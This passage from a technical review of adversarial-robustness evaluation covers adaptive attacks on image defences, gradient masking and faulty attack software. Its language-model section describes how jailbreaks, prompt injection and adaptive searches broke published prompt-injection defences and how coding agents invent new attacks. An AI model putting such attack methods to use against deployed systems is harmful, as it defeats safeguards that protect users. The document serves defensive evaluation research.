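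The attack's objective should be what Tramèr and colleagues call consistent, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent, so even a perfect search can end at an image that the model still classifies correctly. To defeat a classifier and a detector together, a tester can try to make the network's internal features match those of an ordinary photograph from another class. If they match, anything the detector computes from those features will also look ordinary. An attack of this kind succeeded every time against the CIFAR-10 version of the four-term classifier.

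Simple attacks are useful because it is easier to see why they have failed. Another defence, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that compute with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result. A better score on this objective doesn't always mean a stronger attack, because two networks can outvote the third however confident the third is. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at a limit three times as large.

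Some defences fell to little more than better settings. One method trained several networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Its designers had tested it with a long list of attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD, each with 10 steps of a tenth of the limit. Such a run can travel from the original image to the edge of the allowed range and no further. If it starts at a random point near one edge, it can't reach the other. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages, at a limit of 0.01:

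| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Followed by the Brendel and Bethge attack | 5% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far outside the perturbation limit and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It fooled the model on the images where PGD had stopped making progress.

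Several of the thirteen papers also combined their defence with adversarial training. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the new component weakened the attack used during training.

### A classifier that measures distances

Pang and colleagues designed one of the thirteen defences to replace the usual softmax cross-entropy loss in training. Their network $g$ turns an image into a list of features, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. Each class $i$ has a fixed centre $\mu_i$ in that space, and training pulls every image's features towards the centre of its class. The classifier answers with the nearest centre:

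$$f(x) = \arg\min_i \lVert g(x)-\mu_i\rVert_2$$

The designers needed logits to run ordinary attacks, so they used the negative distance to each centre, $z_i = -\lVert g(x)-\mu_i\rVert_2$, and applied softmax and cross-entropy as usual. They did not test an adaptive attack.

Tramèr and colleagues first examined the logits and found that the highest was typically near 0 and the others near −200. With a gap this large, every weight in the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, as it did with defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced the model's accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. Rescaling should not improve an attack that already works properly, so even this modest drop suggested that the original evaluation was flawed. However, the attack with rescaled logits still failed to find most of the adversarial examples that the original evaluation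 had missed.

They then dropped the softmax and attacked the quantity that the classifier uses to decide. For each wrong class $t$ in turn, PGD minimised

$$L_t(x) = \lVert g(x)-\mu_t\rVert_2^2$$

Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031.

The distances between the centres suggest why. The logits indicate that an image's features lie almost on their own centre and 200 away from the others, which would put the centres all about 200 apart. Features within 100 of a wrong centre would then be closer to it than to any other, so a low enough value of this loss would guarantee a mistake.

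Cross-entropy offers no such guarantee, and it also steers the attack in a poor direction. The nine wrong classes have nearly equal logits, so it pulls the features towards all nine centres at once. With ten equally spaced centres, the features must then travel about 134 units to reach a decision boundary, compared with 100 if they move straight towards one wrong centre. The same averaging over wrong classes protected heavily smoothed models from PGD. The averaging cannot account for the whole effect here, because distances in feature space do not translate directly into pixel changes. Tramèr and colleagues also changed the loss and the choice of target together, leaving open whether the margin loss alone would have been enough.

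### A front end that hides the gradient

Pang's defence had unusual logits that a careful tester could spot. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a model with no such obvious oddity. They placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and consists of standard convolutional layers, with a shortcut that carries the image past them. Designers normally add such shortcuts to help gradients flow.

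The researchers froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training with a very small learning rate for one epoch or less. The denoiser barely changes the image, so the combined model was as accurate on unattacked images as the classifier alone. Yet PGD with 50 steps and five restarts almost stopped working against it.

To get past the denoiser, Boytsov and colleagues used a version of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the complete model forwards, but replaces the troublesome component with a simpler one when it computes gradients. The denoiser returns almost the same image it receives, so the attack computes gradients as if the image were unchanged, using the gradient of the classifier alone. Testers commonly do the same with denoising steps that have no gradient at all.

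They also built a randomised version, which chooses one of three models at random for every query. These are the results for CIFAR-10, on 500 test images:

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| ResNet-18 with denoiser | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three ResNet-18s, chosen at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Three ResNet-18s with denoisers, chosen at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

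AutoAttack's gradient attacks left the single model with a denoiser at 75%, but Square Attack would have revealed its weakness. Choosing networks at random protects against Square Attack for a different reason. When each query may go to a different network, a useless change can look helpful by chance. This raised the score of three undefended networks against Square Attack to 76%. PGD was unaffected because networks of the same design share many adversarial examples.

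The combination withstands both kinds of attack because the denoiser blocks the gradient attacks and the random choice blocks the random search. The randomised model with denoisers kept 70% accuracy against Auto-PGD with averaged gradients followed by Square Attack. Robustness was overestimated by more when the underlying classifiers had mild adversarial training, at a limit of 2/255. The randomised version then scored 90.8% under the same kind of combined test, but 18.2% when Boytsov and colleagues made the adversarial images using the classifier alone. Sampling error on 500 images is at most about 4 points, far smaller than the 73-point gap.

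Boytsov and colleagues attribute the effect to gradient masking, with good evidence. The model's accuracy declined unusually slowly as the limit on pixel changes grew, and did not reach zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely. An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs did better than PGD, although it did worse than PGD on conventional adversarially trained models. PGD became effective again when it bypassed the denoiser.

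It is less clear how a nearly invisible change to the image can ruin the gradient. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors but did not find that they were the cause. The denoiser's output may stay close to its input while its slope varies wildly. For example, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than about a quarter of one brightness step, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Training could favour something similar. With the classifier frozen, a denoiser that made only tiny changes could do little to remove adversarial examples, and misleading the PGD attack used in training was an easier way to lower the loss.

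AutoAttack does work against some random mixtures of models. When Boytsov and colleagues mixed three networks of different designs without denoisers, ordinary PGD left accuracy at 64% to 67%. AutoAttack left it at 29% to 47%, slightly below the average for the individual networks under PGD.

### Averaging over a defence's randomness

Against a model with random components, a single gradient describes only one version of the model. The usual remedy is to average gradients over several random draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT:

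$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

The averaging matters because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient. Suppose a defence has three equally likely states, in which the gradient at some pixel is +5, −1 and −1. The average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But a PGD step based on one draw darkens it two times out of three, and more steps won't help, because the pixel drifts in the wrong direction on average. If the attack averages 20 draws before each step, it moves the pixel in the right direction about 94% of the time.

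Randomness also makes attacks harder to score. The four-term classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked misclassified some unaltered images in 5% to 10% of attempts. At a failure rate of 5%, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 14 times has a better than even chance of at least one mistake. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on how many attempts the real system would allow.

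Purification defences have both problems. They try to remove an attacker's changes from the image before the classifier sees it. The best known use a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it in many small steps. Calculating a gradient through all of those steps takes a lot of computing power and is easy to get wrong, so testers have often approximated it.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review that accompanies a set of testing tools, reports that the apparent robustness of these defences collapsed when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws in 2025. Earlier evaluations had also purified each attacked image only once. If an attacked image fools the system in 40% of draws, a single trial records a successful defence 60% of the time, although an attacker with five attempts would succeed 92% of the time. A defender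 could purify the image repeatedly and take a majority vote, which would reject an attack that works in only 40% of draws. According to Talluri, the robustness of the voting versions collapsed too, and a separate study confirmed the main findings. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws per evaluation.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

New randomised models are still hard to judge, as the defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper reports high robustness from a network that never saw an attacked image during training. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then learns the classes. Its features behave like coupled oscillators. Each feature is a rotating arrow, and neighbouring arrows pull one another into alignment over several steps. Habibi and colleagues suggest that if an attack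 disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours will pull them back. The arrows start in random positions, which makes the classifier random.

Habibi and colleagues used the randomised version of AutoAttack, which consists of two forms of Auto-PGD, and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. Five separately trained CIFAR-10 models had a mean robust accuracy of 76.63% at 8/255, and a CIFAR-100 model scored 50.44%. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 73.71% of the top model on RobustBench, which took 358 times as much computation to train, but Habibi and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different protocols. They mainly compare their results with those of earlier random defences, the best of which, a diffusion purifier, scored 71.29%. If Kassis and colleagues are right about purification, that score may be much too high.

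They ran more checks than many papers do:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| PGD images made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

In the last row, images made on another model, without access to the defended one, lowered accuracy about 6 points more than Auto-PGD did with full access. An attacker with full access can always use those same images, so the gradient attacks must have missed many adversarial examples. Stable Neural ODE, an earlier defence that also relies on the dynamics of a network's features, lost 7 points on RobustBench to images made on another model. Direct attacks are usually stronger than transferred images against a conventional robust model. For example, the Mądry model that Fu and colleagues tested scored 85% on images made with another network and about 50%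 under direct attack.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's score is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. On current evidence, the tested model's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, which is already below the purification score they set out to beat.

Their other checks are weaker evidence than they appear. They treat the weakness of Square Attack as a sign that the gradients are informative, since a random search should find fewer adversarial examples than a good gradient attack. But the experiments with random ensembles showed that randomness alone can make Square Attack fail, even when the networks have no robustness. They also note that PGD keeps finding more adversarial examples as it takes more steps. That rules out a completely useless gradient, but the accuracy of a heavily smoothed model declined just as steadily with more steps, and its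 robustness score was still far too high.

The oscillators clearly affect measured robustness. A ResNet-50 with the same predictive training scored 0.17%, while the oscillator network without that training scored 64.98%. Yet when Habibi and colleagues gave each arrow four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on unattacked images rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that the extra freedom lets an attack succeed despite the alignment between neighbours, but they have no theory that predicts which settings will be robust. The difference could also come mainly from worse gradients in the two-dimensional network. Testing that network on adversarial images made with the four-dimensional one would help separate these explanations. A stronger adaptive attack could also start from those images, or replace the oscillator updates with a smoother approximation when computing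 gradients.

### Language models

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody else plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. An attacker can usually write any text at all, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images. Successful attacks are also harder to identify, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge.

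*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that these evaluations are too noisy to compare methods fairly. Common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. The success rate of one standard attack on one model ranged from 71% to 85% across five reasonable set-ups that differed in software details such as message formatting and numerical precision. Two popular judges, applied to more than five million responses, gave success rates that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

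With text, the judge can mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, which makes the model look too weak. Image classification does not have this error, so a failed attack there can only make a model look too robust. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless replies and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance of at least one false success is 63%. Beyer and colleagues therefore ask researchers to separate attacks that get one attempt from those that get many, and to check some of the verdicts by hand. They also ask researchers to report a defence's refusals of harmless requests, because a defence can look safe by refusing too much.

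One of their examples involves an attack family in the sense used for images. Many automated attacks search for text that makes the model give a reply prescribed by the test set. The model R2D2 was trained against one such attack and also resisted others with the same objective. But it remained vulnerable to an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request and depends less on the prescribed reply. Testing R2D2 only with attacks that share this objective would therefore have overestimated its robustness.

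Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their position. One is that small test sets make research affordable and are good enough when the differences are large. Another is that other areas of machine learning have progressed with flawed measures.

The differences were very large in the study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose attack with a small budget and no changes for the defence. Nasr and colleagues prepared four kinds of attack that share a basic loop of proposing a text, scoring the result and revising. One follows gradients, one trains a language model by reinforcement learning, one evolves a population of candidate texts, and one relies on people, more than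 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work:

| What the defence does | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
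| Runs a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

A fixed set of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the adaptive search. Sampling error could not plausibly explain that difference. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, which addresses the worry about unreliable judges.

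The results for MELON show roughly how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how MELON works, and 95% with the full details. A persistent attacker who knew nothing about the defence could therefore exploit most of the weakness, which means the original tests were weak as well as poorly adapted to MELON.

Gradient attacks are usually the best first choice for images, but Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models, because text changes in whole words and a small change in wording can alter the reply unpredictably. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. On a selected group of defences and tasks, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since a case counted as a success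 if any one of several hundred people managed it, although a public system also faces many attackers.

These results cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the tasks differed between defences. They also assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, which are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Skill and automation

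One drawback of adaptive attacks as a scientific test is that the result depends on who carries them out. If an expert spends a month on one defence and a student spends an afternoon on another, the two scores are a poor guide to which defence is better. A failed adaptive attack is even harder to interpret, particularly when the defence's own designers ran it. Fixed sets of attacks like AutoAttack at least apply the same test to every defence. Tramèr and colleagues accepted that the work takes skill, and wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

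Their argument rules out a fixed recipe, but not a program that can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defences from research code and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial versions of the images within the usual limits. It succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unattacked images.

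The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the research implementations. Results on the research implementations improved quickly, from 13% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30% with the newer Claude Opus 4, although the two models were almost level on the exercises. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

An earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent at the time, ran 31 of the 51 research implementations, made 22 differentiable, took a gradient step that worked against 13, and extended that step to a full PGD attack on 11. Many failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. When the gradients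 existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a remedy. A failed attack from one of these agents was therefore weak evidence that a defence worked, and weakest for defences that mask their gradients. The benchmark also sometimes uses simplified versions of the published defences, so a successful attack may not apply to the original.

Agents have since moved from applying known attacks to inventing new ones. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 existing attacks on language models and let them propose, test and revise new algorithms within a fixed computing budget. The new algorithms outperformed all the existing ones, and the paper argues that such automated research should become the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. The fixed budget also partly addresses the problem of comparing defences, because the same agent could apply the same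 effort to each one.

A standard agent could still become another fixed test if researchers kept whichever version of a defence it failed to break. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as targets. A defence is less likely to pass by accident against an agent that adapts to it than against four attacks with fixed settings, but the agent's failures may still follow a pattern, as the failures on old software did.

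## Checks for an inflated robustness score

Some results are impossible if an attack works properly. For example, if a model's accuracy rises when the attacker is allowed to change the image more, the attack has missed adversarial examples. A tester can see this without understanding the defence or knowing its true robust accuracy. Such checks take much less work than a full adaptive attack, and their results often help the tester decide where to begin one.

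### Results a working attack cannot produce

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can turn any photograph into any other, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. At a limit of 128/255, the attacker can still turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model then gives every image the same answer, so robust accuracy should be no better than chance, which is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

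The ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* failed this check. These are the results for a ResNet-20 trained on both ordinary bubbles and borderline marks:

| Limit | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, two-class DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 16.6% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

At a limit of 255/255, PGD could have replaced every bubble image with any other image, yet the model still classified 16.6% of the bubbles correctly. The Auto-PGD column would look suspicious even without its last row, because measured accuracy rises between 4/255 and 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise between these limits, since every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255. Auto-PGD's first steps are twice the limit, so a larger limit probably moved the images further into regions where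 the model is certain and the gradient is zero.

In the same study, a small convolutional network had 50% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 255/255 when the attack used cross-entropy loss, and 0% when it used DLR loss. Chance is 50% for two classes, so a tester who expected accuracy to fall only to chance would have accepted the cross-entropy attack, even though it failed on half the images.

If accuracy doesn't fall to zero at a very large perturbation limit, the attack is unreliable, but the model may still be robust at smaller limits. A ResNet-20 trained only on ordinary bubble images scored 100% at every limit when the attack used cross-entropy loss. When the attack used difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, the model scored 100% at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, and reached zero only at 255/255.

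Giving an attack more steps should never raise the model's measured accuracy. If the attack keeps the best image it finds, a run of 200 steps includes everything that a run of 100 steps with the same start and step size would find. The heavily smoothed model discussed earlier had higher accuracy when Fu and colleagues doubled the number of steps and halved their size, so its score depended heavily on the attack's settings. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps.

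Adding random starts to an attack should lower the robustness score only slightly. A large drop suggests that single runs often get stuck. A small drop is only weak evidence that the score is accurate, because the attack may get stuck in the same way from every start, as seems to have happened with the Adversarial Interpolation model.

Finally, random search and adversarial images made using another model should not do better than gradient attacks with full access to the model being tested. This check revealed the inflated score of the classifier by Xiao and colleagues and raised doubts about the oscillator network's score.

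### When one step does more damage than ten

PGD should normally lower accuracy at least as much as the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) found the opposite in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*. One of their networks recognises phishing websites from 30 numerical features, with about 91% accuracy before any attack. When the attacker could change each standardised feature by up to 0.3, accuracy fell to 30% under FGSM but only to about 72% under PGD.

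They attribute this to PGD's smaller steps and its repeated projection back into the allowed range, which they say make its changes more conservative. They add that earlier studies of tabular data found similar behaviour. But FGSM is limited to the same range, so the projection does not give PGD a smaller range to search.

The step size is a better explanation. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10 from its starting point, while FGSM moved it by 0.30. If PGD started from the original input, it never reached the edge of the allowed range, and the projection had no effect. Repeating the test with steps of a quarter of the limit would show whether the step size was the cause. The network's robust accuracy at 0.3 is at most 30% either way, because FGSM's successes count even where PGD failed.

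Their adversarial training results break an even simpler rule, that accuracy under a working attack cannot exceed accuracy with no attack, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. After adversarial training, a second network, which detects malicious traffic, had 73% accuracy with no attack, but averaged 78% under FGSM and 92% under PGD over limits from 0 to 0.3. Either the attacks or the reported figures must be wrong, and the study's gains from adversarial training are not reliable until someone finds out which.

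### Indicators of Attack Failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic tests that look for problems in the attack's own search. Each one comes with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace the troublesome component with a simpler one when computing gradients |
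| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply among almost identical images | Average over random draws or small random changes |
| Silent success | The attack fooled the model at some step, but its final image does not | Return the best image instead of the last |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
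| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with unlimited perturbations | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the program computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1,\dots,L_s$ at 100 random points very close to it:

$$V = \min\Big(1,\ \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|\Big)$$

The indicator triggers when $V$ is at least 10%. For example, if the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs from that by 0.08 on average at the nearby points, $V$ is 16%, and a single gradient is probably a poor guide.

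For incomplete optimisation, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the best loss found up to step $i$ of $n$. The program measures how much of the total improvement came in the last ten steps:

$$D = \frac{|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)}-\min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

If the best loss improved by 2.5 over the whole run and by 0.1 in the last ten steps, $D$ is 4%. That is above the 1% threshold, so the attack should run longer.

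The order of the tests saves computation. The tester first checks ten images for missing gradients and unstable predictions, because either problem would make a full attack pointless. After fixing any problems, the tester runs the attack on all the images, checks for silent successes, incomplete optimisation and transfer failures, and repeats the attack where necessary. The tester runs the unlimited attack last, if the other checks have found nothing and the earlier attack still fails.

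Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The third column gives the lower of two Auto-PGD scores, one with cross-entropy and one with DLR:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, better loss | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Classifier by Xiao and colleagues | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
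| Ensemble trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack detector | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Classifier that can reject images | 75% | 2% | 3% |

The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it. Compression has no usable gradient, so the defence's designers attacked the network without that step. For 78% of the images, the altered version fooled the network alone but not the complete defence. The corrected attack approximated the gradient of the compression and was designed to make the network misclassify images with high confidence, because such errors are more likely to remain after compression.

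Auto-PGD with the better of the two losses was enough for four of the seven defences, but which loss was better depended on the defence. Distillation still scored 99% under cross-entropy, while the attack detector scored 68% under DLR and the classifier that can reject images scored 20%. This classifier gives all classes nearly equal scores on unfamiliar images, which makes the denominator of DLR extremely small. The repairs helped most on the other three defences, where both losses failed.

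This was a fairly easy test of the indicators, because Pintor and colleagues chose mostly defences that other researchers had already shown to be weak. They also tested an undefended network and an ordinary adversarially trained one, and neither triggered any indicator.

It is harder to tell when a check has raised a false alarm. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six models from leading conferences, and all six triggered the unlimited-perturbation indicator on at least two of ten images. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That conclusion may be too strong, because a search can get stuck far from the original image and still work well within 8/255. The number of triggers was also a poor guide to the size of the error. The model from MMA training had the fewest triggers, yet Croce and Hein's targeted attack had lowered an MMA model's accuracy by more than eight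 points.

### Faults in attack software

Silent success, a programming fault in which an attack finds an adversarial example and then discards it, was once widespread. The appendix to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports it in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. In the original evaluation of Xiao's classifier, it affected 23% of the images. Anyone who tested a defence with one of these versions should run the test again.

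AutoAttack has a related problem when testers use it to make adversarial images on one model and try them on another. If it fails to fool the first model, it returns the original image. If it fails on 40% of the images, the second model receives those images unaltered and looks more robust to transferred attacks than it is.

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model, counting both predictions and gradient computations. AttackBench plots robust accuracy against the perturbation limit and measures the area under the curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks. It compares this area with the one for the best results of all the attacks combined:

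$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy with no attack, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest limit at which the combined attacks break every image. If $\rho$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, the attack's area is 5.5, and the best area is 2, then the optimality is 3.5/7, or 50%.

With a limit on the sum of all the pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original version and about 26% in the ART library. ART used five random starts by default, while the original used one. The extra starts used up the allowed computation before the attack could try smaller limits. This makes ART's version inefficient at finding the smallest change, but the five starts could make it stronger in an ordinary test at a single limit with no cap on computation.

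Other faults would affect any test. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images even with unlimited perturbations, probably because it has trouble finding the misclassified image it starts from. Several other implementations crashed on particular inputs, but at least the tester can notice a crash.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to audit attack code before they use it. They can run the code first on an undefended network, where a good attack should make it misclassify almost every image, and then on a well-studied robust model whose score under the same attack is already known.

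### TRADES and the stationarity check

Even an established training method can mask gradients in some runs and not in others. One such method, TRADES, trains a model to classify ordinary images correctly while penalising differences between the model's predictions for an image and for an attacked version of it. A setting called β controls the weight of the penalty. Talluri cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that the masking depends on β, the batch size and the learning rate. In the affected runs, the PGD score that researchers monitor during training can be far higher than the final AutoAttack score.

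Researchers often keep the version of a model with the highest PGD score during training. If gradient masking appears and disappears over that time, choosing by PGD score may favour versions that mask their gradients.

Li and colleagues looked for masking with the first-order stationarity condition, or FOSC. It measures how much further the loss could rise within the limit if it continued in a straight line from the attack's final image. For a change δ and a limit ε on each pixel, the usual formula is

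$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1 - \langle\delta,\ \nabla_x L\rangle$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, each pixel can change by at most 8, and the gradient at the final image is 0.3 for the first pixel and −0.1 for the second. If the attack has raised the first pixel by 8 and lowered the second by 8, FOSC is 3.2 − 3.2 = 0, and following the gradient cannot improve the attack further. If it has raised both by 8, FOSC is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6, so the attack has not converged. High FOSC values after a normal number of steps suggest a jagged loss surface.

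A FOSC value near zero is less informative. FOSC is exactly zero when the gradient is zero, so an extremely overconfident model would pass the check. It can also be zero at a peak of the cross-entropy loss where the model still gives the right answer.

Li and colleagues also proposed adding random noise to the images during training to prevent the masking. Talluri built FOSC into a screening tool and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. That figure does not measure how many cases of masking the tool missed, which matters more to someone whose model has passed.

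### Similar loss curves, different limits

Some researchers inspect how the loss rises during an attack, and a smooth curve that levels off looks reassuring. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule tested whether such curves reveal how robust a model is. He adversarially trained the same small network on photographs of clothing at a limit of 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and again at 0.2:

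| | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 86.0% | 84.4% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 0.1 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy under PGD at 0.2 | 8.4% | 68.2% |

The average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 for one model and 0.440 for the other. Durgule contrasts this with the gap of almost 60 points in robust accuracy, but that gap appears at a limit of 0.2. The curves come from attacks at a limit of 0.1, where the models' robust accuracies were only 2.3 points apart. The comparison shows that behaviour at one limit does not predict robustness at a larger one. It doesn't show that the curves fail to distinguish the models at 0.1.

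Average loss can still be misleading because the same average can correspond to different numbers of errors. If ten images each have a cross-entropy loss of 0.4, the model gives each correct class a probability of about 67% and classifies all ten images correctly. If nine have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3.1, the average is also 0.4, but the model misclassifies one image.

Durgule also measured how similar the gradients were at successive steps. At the first step, the average cosine similarity was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Unsteady gradients can be a sign of masking, but the model trained at 0.2 also had the higher score, 68.2%. He did not run AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so some of that score could be the result of masking.

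### How a fragile model can pass every check

A defence can pass all these checks even if almost every image has an adversarial example within 8/255. This could happen if the model's gradients are misleading only within 10/255 of each original image. An attack limited to 8/255 never leaves that region, so more steps and random restarts don't help. With unlimited perturbations, the attack takes larger steps, escapes the region and reduces accuracy to zero, as it should. Random search may fail because the model's scores barely change near the image, and adversarial images transferred from another model may fail because that model is too different.

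The checks compare attacks with one another, or run them with a perturbation limit so large that the correct result is known in advance. None of them counts the adversarial examples that every attack missed. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot prove that a program has none. For example, the MeanSparse defence did not trigger AutoAttack's warning, but its robustness score still fell several points under an attack that replaced its gradient.

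### A reporting plan for a hypothetical defence

Imagine a CIFAR-10 classifier that passes each image through a learned filter and was trained with softened labels. Its designers use 1,000 test images and a limit of 8/255. The model classifies 880 images correctly with no attack and 620 under 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, so they could report 62% robust accuracy. A more careful evaluation would go like this:

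1. **Measure entropy and logits before attacking.** On a typical image, the correct logit is 1.3 above each of the other nine. The correct class therefore has a probability of 29%, and the entropy is 2.16 out of a possible 2.30. Nothing here will vanish through rounding, but cross-entropy will pull towards nine wrong classes almost equally. (The gradient imbalance ratio is another quick measurement, though an unreliable one.)
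2. **Rescale the logits.** The testers repeat PGD with the logits multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They count an image as broken if any scale works.
3. **Aim at every wrong class.** They run a margin-loss attack on each of the nine wrong classes, with a step size that shrinks during the run.
4. **Search in other ways.** They run Square Attack, and they try images made on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one.
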